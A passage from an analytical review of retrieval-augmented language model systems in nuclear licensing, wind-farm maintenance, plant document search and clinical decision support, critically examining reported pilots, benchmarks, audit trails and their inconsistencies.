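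For all other sections, the software sends the model one package containing the best passages, their provenance records, the facts from the graph and the coverage estimate. The model cannot search the stores itself, but the only safeguard against it drawing on its training is an instruction not to.

The prompt requires the model to cite a passage for every factual claim. The software saves one copy of the draft with the citations, as the audit record, and a clean copy for reading. Where the passages do not cover a required topic, the model has to write "INFORMATION NOT AVAILABLE" and name the topic. These gap markers let the model leave out one topic and still draft the rest of the section. The software collects the markers, removes duplicates and adds the earlier warnings to produce a list of missing information for the licensing team.

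The software then runs a similarity check, which Mandelli and colleagues call semantic grounding. It computes the cosine similarity between each sentence of the draft and every passage in the package, and flags a sentence for human review if its best match is below 0.30. Flagged sentences stay in the draft because an introductory remark may be harmless and have no counterpart in the evidence. As an optional step, a second instance of a language model can then judge the flagged sentences and log whether the evidence contradicts them or fails to support them. The operator could submit this log to the NRC with the report.

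Once all the sections exist, a program extracts every physical value with a unit and looks for parameters whose values differ between sections. If one section gives the rated power as 5 watts and another as 5.5 watts, a person has to decide which is right. The program compares the values as text, so it also reports a conflict between "500 psi" and "3.45 MPa", which are the same pressure. It cannot detect a wrong value that all the sections share.

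### The pilot at Idaho State University

The primary evidence included the licence conditions, the technical specifications and a 2024 amendment to the safety report. Supporting evidence included earlier safety reports from 2003 and 2021, operating manuals and studies of the fuel. The remaining documents were general guidance and standards. Preparing the documents took about 20 minutes and produced about 3,800 passages, tables and figures. The embedding index held about 2,600 of these. The system then drafted the report in about 90 minutes.

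| Pilot result | Number |
|---|---|
| Sections in the report | 53 |
| Sections drafted by the model | 47 |
| Model-drafted sections with gap markers | 28 |
| Gap markers | 201 |
| Unsupported claims about systems the reactor lacks | 6 |
| Critical factual errors | 4 |
| Parameters with conflicting values | 3 |
| Sections drafted again | 9 |

The conflicting parameters were the rated thermal power, the coolant flow rate and the core's excess reactivity (how far the core could exceed what it needs to sustain a chain reaction). For thermal power, one source gave a design limit from before an amendment. Either a superseded document had contributed to the draft or a current one repeated the old figure. The registry marks the status of whole documents only, so it would not help in the second case. The coolant flow rates were measured under different conditions, so both may have been correct. People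 resolved all three conflicts within one working day.

Mandelli and colleagues consider the 201 gap markers a success. They argue that a human author might write around missing information so fluently that nobody would notice, whereas the team could tell from the markers which documents to look for. They attribute the gaps to an incomplete set of primary documents.

A marker is more useful than an invented value, but it doesn't establish that the whole corpus lacks the fact. The model receives only the retrieved passages, and the search may have missed the relevant one. Someone would have to search the documents by hand for a sample of the missing facts to find out, and the paper reports no such check. It also has no human draft for comparing the number of silent gaps.

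Some failures were purely technical. In three sections the model got stuck repeating gap markers, and one of these sections grew to more than 180,000 characters. The team then limited every section to 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A section on the reactor's control system failed because its evidence package was too large, so the team cut the number of retrieved passages from 16 to 4. The model could then finish the section, but with far less evidence on an important system. Mandelli and colleagues do not report whether the new draft had more gaps.

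### How the wrong fuel entered the draft

Uranium is low-enriched if less than 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched at 20% or more. Enrichment affects the behaviour of the core and the security of the fuel. The AGN-201M's fuel is low-enriched uranium dioxide mixed with polyethylene, a plastic. One section of the draft wrongly described the fuel as highly enriched, and another omitted the unusual combination of uranium dioxide and plastic.

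In both cases, the search had returned general NRC guidance for other types of reactor. When the model called the fuel highly enriched, it may therefore have been following its instruction to treat the retrieved evidence as authoritative, and it could have cited a real document in support. That instruction works only if the evidence is about the right reactor.

The audit trail is still useful here, because anyone who doubted the sentence could open the cited source, see that it was about another reactor and correct the search. But they would have to doubt it first, and a fluent sentence with a citation gives them no reason to.

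The team corrected both sections by changing the search hint so that the system searched specifically for the AGN-201M's low-enriched fuel specifications. Only someone who already knew what the fuel was could have written that hint. The correction shows that the team can fix a known error without changing the code, but not that the system would avoid a similar error when nobody knows the answer in advance.

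Mandelli and colleagues say that adapting the system to another type of reactor would require new templates but no retraining of the models. The fuel error suggests how much depends on those templates. Much of the protection against such errors comes from engineers who know which systems a reactor lacks and which documents to prefer, and who write this down before the first draft.

### False sentences that would pass the checks

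Similarity in meaning is a poor test of entailment. "The fuel is low-enriched uranium" and "The fuel is highly enriched uranium" contradict each other, but they share a subject and nearly all their words, so their similarity is probably far above 0.30. A false sentence on the right subject can therefore pass. The check is best at finding sentences that have little to do with any passage, such as introductions.

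The check also compares each sentence with all the passages in the package, not just the one it cites, so a sentence with the wrong citation still passes if another passage resembles it. The judge does not catch these errors because it receives only the flagged sentences. For the same reason, it would never see a false sentence that closely resembled the evidence, which is also the kind a human reviewer is most likely to miss.

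Under the checks Mandelli and colleagues describe, a sentence has neither a citation nor a flag for human review if the model leaves out the citation and the sentence scores above 0.30. The checks therefore do not guarantee the paper's claim that every sentence either cites a passage or carries a flag.

It would be better to have the judge compare every sentence with the passage it cites, though this would be slower. The judge could still approve the statement about highly enriched uranium if the guidance described a reactor with such fuel. To reject the statement, the judge would also need to identify which reactor the passage was about.

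The authors acknowledge that 0.30 is a rule of thumb calibrated on the Idaho State documents, and that highly specialised vocabulary elsewhere might cause too many false alarms. They do not report how many sentences the check flagged in the pilot, how many of those were wrong, or how many wrong sentences it missed. It is also unclear whether they used the judge.

Mandelli and colleagues reply to such objections that the system is not meant to produce error-free drafts. They argue that no system can guarantee that a model will write only supported text, so a reasonable goal is to make the remaining uncertainty visible and let reviewers concentrate on it. This is sensible for a draft that experts will edit. But testing it requires counting how many errors the software had flagged before a person found them, and the paper contains no such count. They credit a review after the run with identifying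 the fuel errors, and do not mention a flag on either one.

### Who judged the drafts, and counts that do not match

Mandelli and colleagues assessed their own system and mention no outside reviewer. They do not define a critical factual error or explain how they established that no unsupported claims remained after the second draft. They also do not name the language model, so another team could not repeat the run. The PSAM 18 conference accepted their abstract and has listed the full paper as under review.

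Several figures in the paper are also hard to reconcile:

- The results table contains four critical factual errors, while the text describes two sections with errors. Two sections could contain four errors, but the text explains only one in each.
- According to one passage, six sections on systems the reactor lacks needed no text from the model, because the templates declared them not applicable. A later passage attributes wrong information to the model in all six cases, because nobody had yet made those declarations. If the model drafted these sections, it drafted 53 sections in the first run, not 47.
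- The text accounts for six failed sections (three with repetition, one that was too large and two with factual errors), but the team redrafted nine.
- The evidence package that supposedly exceeded the model's limit had 30,499 tokens, and the limit was 32,768. A likely explanation is that the limit includes the answer, which would have had only 2,269 tokens left.
- The corpus had about 140 documents, but the knowledge graph has only 28 document nodes. The authors also describe the stored passages as coming from the primary and supporting evidence, which leaves it unclear how general guidance got into the search results.

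Most of these differences may have simple explanations, and none shows that the system doesn't work. The uncertainty about the six sections matters most, because those declarations are the main protection against describing systems that do not exist. If the templates were incomplete during the first run, the pilot shows what happens without that protection, and only the repaired sections provide evidence that it works.

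### Another drafting test at the same laboratory

In a separate project, nuclear safety analysts at Idaho National Laboratory did review the output and comment on it. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026), which O'Rear also co-authored, describes using a pre-release Microsoft tool with OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft one chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor.

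The analysts found the same kind of contamination as in the Idaho State pilot. The chapter described emergency core cooling and reactor control with boric acid, neither of which is part of this design. It also gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can only host reactors of up to 20 megawatts. The analysts still estimated that starting from this draft would save about half the time of writing the chapter by hand, but nobody timed the work.

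In another error, the tool gave the limit on leakage from the containment building as 10,500 cubic centimetres per second, when the design document sets it at 5,500. No source contained the wrong figure, so it did not come from documents about the wrong reactor. Mandelli and colleagues argue that auditing a draft means auditing the chain of evidence, not the model. Here the evidence was correct, and the model or another part of the tool changed the number. A similarity check would probably have passed the sentence, because it differed from a true one mainly in a single figure. The parameter scan would have found the error only if another section had given the right value.

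Newer models did better on the section with the leakage limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the limit as 5,500 when Sinha Roy and colleagues used the same prompt in ordinary chatbots. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researchers rated both models 5 for factual correctness and the Microsoft tool 2. Each system wrote only one section, and the chatbots handled documents differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. But it suggests that the model's quality matters even when the documents are meant to supply every fact.

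Sinha Roy and colleagues varied the minimum relevance score that a passage needed to be retrieved. At 20%, the draft included features common at nuclear sites, such as decontamination facilities, that had no clear basis in the project's documents. At 100%, the draft stayed closer to its sources but lost useful details, including the wind and snow loads for the building. The researchers judged these drafts by reading them and warn that the tool's output varies from run to run.

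### What the regulator has seen

Mandelli and colleagues do not say which filing their draft was for. It may be an update that the NRC has already ordered. In February 2025, the NRC removed the expiry date from Idaho State's licence and required an updated safety report by 29 May 2026 (Hardesty, 2025, *Order Modifying Licenses*). The university asked in September 2025 to postpone the deadline to 31 December 2026, according to a list of licensing actions from TRTR, an association of research reactors.

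One of the paper's main arguments applies less directly if the draft is for this update. Hudson (2025), in *Final Safety Analysis Report (FSAR) Updates*, told reactor operators that the NRC does not treat an update as a licensing action and will not send requests for additional information about it. NRC staff expect to spend 20 to 40 hours on a review and focus on the changes. An officer of the licensee must certify that the update presents the changes accurately. An error in a drafted section would therefore be less likely to delay an approval and more likely to remain in the report, so the university would have to do most of the checking.

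The NRC does not appear to have commented publicly on the Idaho State pilot. It has discussed the subject more generally, most recently at its 15 September 2026 workshop on AI in nuclear applications.

The US Department of Energy, which funded both Idaho projects, is moving ahead with similar tools, including Gordian, a RAG system from Everstar. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian drafted a licensing document for a generic gas-cooled reactor from NRC documents, federal regulations and three safety analyses by human experts. The department wants AI to write first drafts and experts to refine and review them. It also wants a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and the project team hopes to set up a formal working group with the NRC, the society reports.

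The Department of Energy also plans a "reviewing agent" that will compare AI-written documents with NRC guidance before submission. Such an agent could find required topics missing from a draft, but it could not determine from general guidance that the AGN-201M's fuel is low-enriched, because that fact is in the reactor's own documents.

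## Maintenance advice at wind farms and document search at a nuclear plant

A technician who asks how to repair a wind turbine may act on the answer the same day, while reviewers may have months to find an error in a reactor's safety report. *RAGuard* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for offshore wind maintenance that writes such answers and reserves places among its sources for safety rules. The operator of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California instead chose a tool that mainly finds documents for engineers to read.

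### How RAGuard reserves places for safety documents

Suppose a technician asks an ordinary RAG system how to replace a yaw motor, which turns a turbine to face the wind. Many passages in the manual mention yaw motors and score highly. The rules on preventing falls also apply to the job, but they don't mention yaw motors, so they may rank too low to be included in the prompt.

RAGuard keeps technical manuals in one index and safety documents in another. It searches both and takes a fixed number of passages from each, so a safety rule competes only with other safety rules. If K is the total number of places in the prompt, then

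K = k_know + k_safe,

where k_know is the number reserved for technical passages and k_safe the number reserved for safety passages. The prompt shows the two groups under separate headings and asks the model for a procedure followed by safety considerations.

An extension called SafetyClamp can leave some places unreserved, so that K is larger than k_know + k_safe. It retrieves a larger pool of candidates, fills the reserved places first and gives the unreserved ones to the highest-scoring remaining passages from either index.

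In the following invented example, the prompt has room for ten passages. T1 to T10 are the best technical passages for the yaw motor question, and S1 to S7 are the best safety passages. Every technical passage scores higher than every safety passage. The technician needs T6, which gives the tightening torque for the bolts, and S4, which requires a rescue plan.

| Method | Reserved places | Passages in the prompt | Bolt torque (T6) | Rescue plan (S4) |
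|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | None | T1–T10 | Yes | No |
| RAGuard | 3 technical, 7 safety | T1–T3, S1–S7 | No | Yes |
| SafetyClamp, 4 open places | 3 technical, 3 safety | T1–T7, S1–S3 | Yes | No |
| SafetyClamp, no open places | 5 technical, 5 safety | T1–T5, S1–S5 | No | Yes |

SafetyClamp fills the open places using the same scores that had ranked technical passages above the safety rules, so they all go to technical passages. None of the four prompts contains both facts.

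### The benchmark and its results

Walker and colleagues wrote the benchmark themselves. It has 100 maintenance questions, each with a correct technical answer and the relevant excerpts from two British regulations, one on work equipment and one on work at height. They describe the questions as real-world queries but don't say where the questions came from or mention any outside expert checking them.

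They tested embedding search, BM25 keyword search and a hybrid of the two, and tried 1,330 combinations of settings with up to ten passages in the prompt. The table shows the settings with the best average of technical and safety recall, which measure how often the search found the passages it should have.

| Search | Method | Places | Technical recall | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Ordinary RAG | 10 shared | 92.5% | 9% |
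| Embedding | RAGuard | 3 technical, 7 safety | 53.5% | 92% |
| Embedding | SafetyClamp | 5 technical, 5 safety | 79% | 95% |
| Hybrid | Ordinary RAG | 4 shared | 59.5% | 1% |
| Hybrid | RAGuard | 1 technical, 4 safety | 38% | 74% |
| Hybrid | SafetyClamp | 3 technical, 4 safety | 58.5% | 71% |
| Keyword | Ordinary RAG | 2 shared | 25% | 0% |
| Keyword | RAGuard | 1 technical, 2 safety | 16.5% | 15% |
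| Keyword | SafetyClamp | 2 technical, 2 safety | 25% | 15% |

With embedding search, ordinary RAG almost always missed the safety rules. RAGuard usually found at least some of them, but it often missed the repair instructions because the manual had only three places in the search results. The keyword results show that reserving places for safety rules helps little if the search can't find the right rule in the safety index.

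These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Walker and colleagues chose the settings on the same 100 questions they used to measure performance. The comparison between RAGuard and SafetyClamp is also hard to interpret. None of the best SafetyClamp settings has an open place, so by the paper's formulas SafetyClamp should select the same passages as RAGuard with the same split. The top seven passages in a list always include the top five, so RAGuard with seven safety places should have at least as high a recall as SafetyClamp with five. But RAGuard's recall was 92% and SafetyClamp's was 95%. Either the software differs from its description or one of the figures is wrong.

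Later in the paper, safety recall for embedding search is much lower, at 4.25% for ordinary RAG, 51.75% for RAGuard and 43.75% for SafetyClamp. RAGuard's technical recall is 66.5%, which suggests a different split of the ten places. The abstract appears to use these later figures, since it gives safety recall as more than 50%. Walker and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A simple count out of 100 questions could not produce 43.75%, so perhaps the later figures give the average share of required rules found, and the earlier ones count questions for which the search found at least one.

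The strictest measure is how often the search found every required safety rule. RAGuard did so for 7% of the questions and SafetyClamp for 6%. For the rest, the model would have to write its safety advice with at least one required rule missing from its sources. Walker and colleagues call this a critical gap and suggest reserving more places, searching repeatedly or checking the results afterwards.

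Adding more passages to the prompt looks feasible, since embedding search took less than 3 milliseconds even with SafetyClamp and the researchers report ample room left. Ten technical passages plus five safety passages might avoid much of the trade-off, but the researchers didn't test prompts with more than ten passages.

They also did not test the written answers. The answer format has a heading for safety considerations even if the search has missed some of the rules. If two of three required checks appear under it, the technician has no reason to suspect that the third is missing. An auditor could find the omission only by comparing the answer with a complete list of the rules for that job.

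### What Neutron searches at Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs Diablo Canyon, announced in November 2024 that it would install Neutron Enterprise, a product of the local startup Atomic Canyon. Its founder, Trey Lauderdale, described the product as essentially an AI-powered search engine, according to Latitude Media's *PG&E deploys nation’s first generative AI model for nuclear at Diablo Canyon*. The product's embedding models learned nuclear vocabulary from 53 million pages of public NRC documents. Atomic Canyon trained them on a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, so the laboratory is a partner and not an independent evaluator.

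In April 2025, the first users could search only public regulatory documents, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025). PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports in the third quarter of that year, using text recognition to make more of them searchable. Neutron runs on computers at the plant without cloud access to keep internal documents on site. According to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee* (2026), a PG&E representative later said that regular use had begun in August 2025. That fits the timetable, though KCBX does not say which documents Neutron covered by then.

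Neutron returns documents and writes short summaries of them. The Markup points out that a summary may be wrong, although the document itself stays unchanged. Lauderdale said the company's embedding models were less likely to hallucinate, but those models only help to rank passages, so they do not make the summaries accurate.

### Claims by the companies and evidence from outside

Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, told The Markup that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, and that Neutron would greatly reduce this. That is roughly the work of seven or eight full-time employees. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* repeats the goal of cutting searches "from hours to seconds". Both statements predate regular use, so the savings they describe are forecasts. A fair measure of the time saved would also have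 to include the time spent reading the documents and checking the summaries.

Lauderdale argues that a failed search carries little risk because workers can go back to the old way of searching. That fallback works if Neutron returns nothing useful, but a worker who gets nine relevant procedures may not realise that Neutron missed a tenth that changes one of them.

The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee has provided the closest thing to an outside assessment. The CPUC, California's utilities regulator, describes it as an independent three-member body that monitors the plant's safety. The committee first learned of the Neutron deal from media reports, according to The Markup. After fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025, it called the plant's use of AI positive and had no safety concerns.

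PG&E demonstrated Neutron to Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the committee, in December 2025. In February 2026, he told the committee that people at the plant still make the decisions and check that the information is correct, KCBX reports. He saw no significant safety concern but recommended frequent reviews because the technology could affect safety. A demonstration can show how people use a tool, but not how often it misses a document or writes a wrong summary. Neither KCBX nor The Markup reports independent evidence that Neutron is accurate or saves time.

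Most of what is known about the NRC's involvement comes from the companies. Lauderdale told The Markup that Atomic Canyon briefs the NRC voluntarily and that he would not claim an official relationship. Zawalick said in December 2024 that she had recently met the commission's AI working group. Neither amounts to regulatory approval. An NRC-sponsored report from October 2024 found fewer than 100 AI-related gaps in the commission's regulations, but no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could help fill them.

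### From finding documents to writing answers

Lauderdale said in 2025 that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant right now. Yet at the time of the launch, executives from both companies told Utility Dive that Neutron could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating plants. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a technology policy group, accepted that document search could be helpful but doubted that generative AI would be used only for that.

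In August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that its newer product, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), was available across the North American nuclear fleet. The company developed it with three industry organisations, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which shares reports of past events among plants. NIVA answers questions in plain language with citations to source records. It also searches reports of past events by meaning and lets users ask follow-up questions about the results. A troubleshooting function is in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

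Nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI tools in 2026 and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Atomic Canyon calls NIVA's pilot successful and says users have begun to see benefits. Widespread adoption suggests plants find the product promising, but it is not evidence that the citations support the answers.

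Kneese's prediction has therefore partly come true within the industry. Giving troubleshooting advice brings a language model closer to decisions about equipment, though it is still far from controlling a reactor.

### Government guidance on language models and safety decisions

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives the most direct official advice on such decisions in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It published the document on 3 December 2025 with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controls of a dam or a water treatment plant.

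The agencies write that AI such as large language models (LLMs) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for these environments, where safety means physical safety. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can generate plausible but false information. They also state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. The guidance is voluntary.

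The agencies' guidance does not rule out either RAGuard or Neutron, because a system that finds or explains a procedure leaves the decision to a person. But the agencies warn that false information can lead decision-makers into unsafe conditions, and that people who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it. In RAGuard's test, searches rarely found all the required rules, so people who relied on it too heavily could easily miss some.

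CISA and its partners recommend logging inputs and outputs for auditing. Their example, a system that predicts when equipment will need maintenance, has an audit trail with timestamps and all operating data. A document search system should also log the passages that ranked below the cutoff, since a missed safety rule may be among them.

### Who puts the documents together

An engineer who receives only a list of documents has to read them, decide which apply and combine them. This takes longer than reading a finished answer, but the engineer sees each rule in its original wording and context, as with the extractive answers in the Stanford experiment. Responsibility is also clearer, because the engineer both combines the documents and makes the decision. When a model combines them, the engineer is still responsible for the decision but has to check the model's synthesis. Expert reviewers in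 the reactor licensing pilot had time to do this, but a technician halfway through a repair may not.

Neutron's summaries blur the distinction. If an engineer reads only the summary, the model has in effect done the synthesis, even though PG&E describes the tool as a "copilot" and not a decision-maker. The plant could log how often engineers open the document before acting on a summary, which would show whether they do the checking that McWhorter described.

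RAGuard's separate indexes would also work without a written answer. The screen could show repair instructions in one list and safety rules in another, with links to the full text. This would keep the instructions from crowding out the rules, although the technician would still miss any rule the search had not found.

Some rules don't require a search. CISA and its partners advise operators to consider whether an established method would meet their needs before they adopt AI. If certain checks apply to every job at height, a maintenance planner can attach a fixed checklist to each of those jobs. The planner can then use the search for details that vary, such as the torque for a particular bolt.

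## Medical retrieval as proposed, and as tested stage by stage

Most designers of medical RAG systems let the model combine the documents and rely on an audit trail so that a doctor can check the result. Two recent papers describe what such a trail could contain. In a much larger study, Kim and colleagues had medical experts follow the evidence through an ordinary RAG system. On average, its answers were slightly worse than those the same models wrote without documents.

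### A framework on paper and a working assistant

*An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, February 2026) proposed a system that would advise doctors on individual patients. Its knowledge base would hold guidelines, drug interaction data, textbooks and research papers. Each item's provenance record would include the authors, date, version and section, a grade for strength of evidence, and a warning if the underlying studies had left out important groups of patients. The system would also log every change to the knowledge base, so an auditor could reconstruct its contents on the day of a recommendation. In the tavoridine case, the auditor could check whether staff had added the 2025 label before the doctor asked about the dose.

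The system would first translate the doctor's words into standard medical concepts, because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, and keyword search doesn't distinguish them. It would then run keyword and embedding searches, drop passages with low relevance scores and have a model write an answer with a reference for each claim. A second model, the critic, would check that the cited text supports the recommendation before the doctor sees it.

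A sample log entry has eight fields: the time, user, session, question, patient data, retrieved documents, chain of inference and final answer. The hospital would keep the clinical data in its own storage and write only a hash of each entry to a ledger shared by authorised institutions. The hash would reveal later tampering, but the log would still be incomplete because the sample entry has no field for the model version, the full prompt or the passages that ranked too low to be used, all of which an auditor needs.

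Alu and Oluwadare illustrate the design with a patient who has low blood pressure and may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The imagined system finds the 2021 guidelines of the Surviving Sepsis Campaign and advises 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight. It labels this a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence. The published guideline also rates the evidence as low quality, but it rates the recommendation as weak, a downgrade from the previous edition. A doctor who relied on the system's label would give the advice more weight than the guideline supports, and a tamper-proof log would preserve the error without correcting it.

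The two researchers say they built no prototype and tested nothing. They plan to try the design on exam questions, with and without the verification step, and then with 50 to 60 clinicians. They write that every assertion would "by construction" have a known source, but acknowledge that RAG systems can attach the wrong citation. The guarantee therefore depends on how often the search and the critic make mistakes, which nobody has measured for this design.

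Turker Sener, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Bound Clinical Decision Support with RAG*, built an assistant that logs every step from reading the documents to answering. It also stores snapshots of its passage collection so that researchers can repeat an experiment on the same version. The team prompts the model, one of Google's open Gemma models, to write only supported statements or decline. The assistant runs on a server with a single graphics processor, and the team released the code.

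They report a retrieval recall of 0.86 and an attribution accuracy of 0.91, and say the assistant significantly outperformed both an ordinary RAG system and a model without retrieval. The abstract doesn't give the number of questions or explain how the team judged attribution. Recall also depends on the corpus, because the right passage is easier to find in a small curated collection than among millions. The assistant is good evidence that versioning and full logging are within a small team's means, but weaker evidence about the quality of its answers.

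### Two hundred questions with and without documents

Kim and colleagues wanted to test a typical system, so they reviewed 29 papers on medical RAG and chose the most common retriever, MedCPT. It is an embedding model trained on searches of PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Their corpus of more than 50 million articles and passages combined PubMed, Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a collection of articles for exam preparation.

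Half of the 200 questions came from real patients on an online consultation platform, and the other half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, each answered every question once with the 16 top-ranked passages and once without any, for a total of 800 answers.

Each question had a list of must-have statements, the facts a correct answer needs, and the lists contained 1,925 statements in total. The statements for the patients' questions came from doctors' answers, and GPT-4o extracted those for the exam questions from experts' explanations. Nine of the 18 annotators checked passages and references. The other nine, all medical residents or fellows, judged the answers.

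The total of 80,502 annotations is high because each comparison counts separately. The annotators compared 1,925 must-have statements with 16 passages each, which makes 30,800 annotations, and the models' 1,627 references with the same passages, which makes 26,032. They also judged whether 15,970 statements in the answers were true, and compared each must-have statement with all four answers, which accounts for the remaining 7,700.

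### How much evidence the search found and the models cited

The largest loss occurred in the search, before either model had written a word.

| Result for the top 16 passages | Patients' questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements covered | 40% | 26% | 33% |

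The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 82% of exam questions and 63% of patients' questions. Results were poor even though the standard was lenient, as a passage counted as relevant if it supported only part of one must-have statement. Exam questions did worse, probably because they contain long case histories in which many details have little to do with the diagnosis.

The models then made poor use of what the search had found. On average, about 3.5 of the 16 passages were relevant. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages per question and 2.6 irrelevant ones, while Llama cited 1.2 and 1.6. Kim and colleagues express this as a selection precision of 41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama, and a recall of 49% and 28%. (The averages imply a recall of 34% for Llama, a figure that also appears in the paper. The two may differ because several references can match one passage.)

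Evidence coverage fell by nearly 10% when the researchers counted only the passages the models cited. They usually write "%" to mean percentage points, so the cited passages probably contained a little under a quarter of the necessary facts.

Selection precision differs from citation precision. For selection precision, a passage that supports a true but inessential sentence counts as irrelevant, even though the citation may be good. Of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages, 95.2% were true.

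In total, 10.2% of GPT-4o's references and 37.8% of Llama's did not come from the search. The researchers could not find 77.2% of these Llama references online, so about 29% of all Llama's references were unverifiable, compared with just over 1% of GPT-4o's. References from outside the search are one of the easier problems to fix, because software can reject any reference that matches no retrieved passage, as deterministic quoting does.

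### What retrieval did to the answers

Retrieval lowered every average score for both models.

| Measure | Change for GPT-4o | Change for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without a false statement | −6.0 points | −1.0 point |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Answers with all must-have statements | −2.5 points | −2.5 points |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 points | −5.4 points |

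An answer failed the first measure if it contained a single false statement. GPT-4o without retrieval passed on 68% of the 200 questions, so the 6-point drop means 12 fewer answers were free of errors. Llama started at 39.5%, so its score had less room to fall.

Kim and colleagues then sorted the must-have statements by whether the search had found support for them and whether the model had cited it. The table shows how many of these statements the answers included without retrieval and with it.

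| Supporting passage | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

RAG worked as intended when the search found the evidence and the model used it. But about two thirds of the must-have statements belong in the last row, where the models left out facts they had included when answering without retrieval. Retrieval seems to have narrowed the answers to the topics the passages covered.

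This kind of loss is hard to see in an audit trail. The log of a RAG answer contains the retrieved passages and the text written from them, but not the fuller answer the model might have given without them. A hospital would have to run the same questions with and without retrieval to find the difference.

### A traceable answer that was worse

One question involved a prolactin level of 28 nanograms per millilitre. The upper limit for this hormone varies between laboratories and depends on the patient's sex and whether the patient is pregnant. GPT-4o judged the level normal without retrieval but abnormal with it, apparently because a retrieved passage put the upper limit at 25. That limit did not fit the context of the question.

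Suppose the answer cites this passage. An auditor can open the source, confirm in the log that the system retrieved it and follow the link from the sentence. The passage also entails the sentence, since 28 is more than 25. The answer would pass all these checks and still be worse than the one without sources. To find the error, the auditor needs a good log and enough medical knowledge to tell whether the limit applies to this patient. The error about the Idaho reactor's fuel was of the same kind.

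A stricter entailment check could catch another of the errors. A patient asked for the safest amount of Advil (ibuprofen) to take at one time, and GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 milligrams. Several retrieved studies had used 400 milligrams as the standard single dose for adults, but that doesn't establish that it is the safest.

Some answers addressed the wrong question. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the length of the flu season with retrieval, but the length of the illness without it. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy, because the search had returned passages about her and about a 1992 film. A curated medical corpus like the one Alu and Oluwadare propose would probably have prevented the poison ivy error, but not the one about prolactin.

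### Filtering the passages and rewriting the question

Kim and colleagues tested two remedies that leave the retriever and the answering model unchanged. In one, evidence filtering, another model reads each passage with the question and classifies whether the passage contains supporting evidence. The system removes passages that do not.

Models that had not been trained for the task filtered passages poorly. GPT-4o recognised only 32% of the relevant passages, and more than half of the passages Llama kept were irrelevant. Training Llama on 3,200 expert-labelled passages raised its precision to 59% and its recall to 66%. The trained filter still discards about a third of the relevant passages, so an auditor would need a log of what it removed.

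In the other remedy, query reformulation, the model first reasons through the question step by step and chooses an answer, and the system searches with this text instead of the question. This condenses a long case history into a shorter text about the likely diagnosis and adds medical context to a short question. For the question about poison ivy, a draft answer might mention a rash and the plant's oil, which would steer the search away from comic books. On one set of exam questions, reformulation raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32%, as judged by the trained filter rather than the experts.

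The researchers tested both remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions. These are Llama's scores when the search returned 32 passages:

| Question set | No retrieval | Standard RAG | RAG with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 74.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 73.8% | 73.8% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical subjects | 62.0% | 64.2% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 64.8% |
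| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 21.8% |

The largest gains over no retrieval were 12 points on MedMCQA, which consists of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, and 8.2 points on the very difficult MedXpertQA. But standard RAG alone accounted for 9.2 of the 12 points on MedMCQA. GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. It did not improve on the other three sets, where it scored between 86% and 93% without retrieval.

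These are the best results from tests with six different numbers of passages. They were selected using the same questions that measure the gain, so a hospital should expect a somewhat smaller gain. The scores also count only correct choices. The experts did not repeat their annotation with the improved system, so we don't know whether its references were better or its written answers more complete.

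Reformulation is risky when the model's draft answer is wrong, because the system then searches for text that resembles the wrong answer and may well find some. The final answer can then cite a source that the system looked for only after the model had reached its conclusion, which is close to post-hoc citation. An auditor could recognise this only if the log includes the draft.

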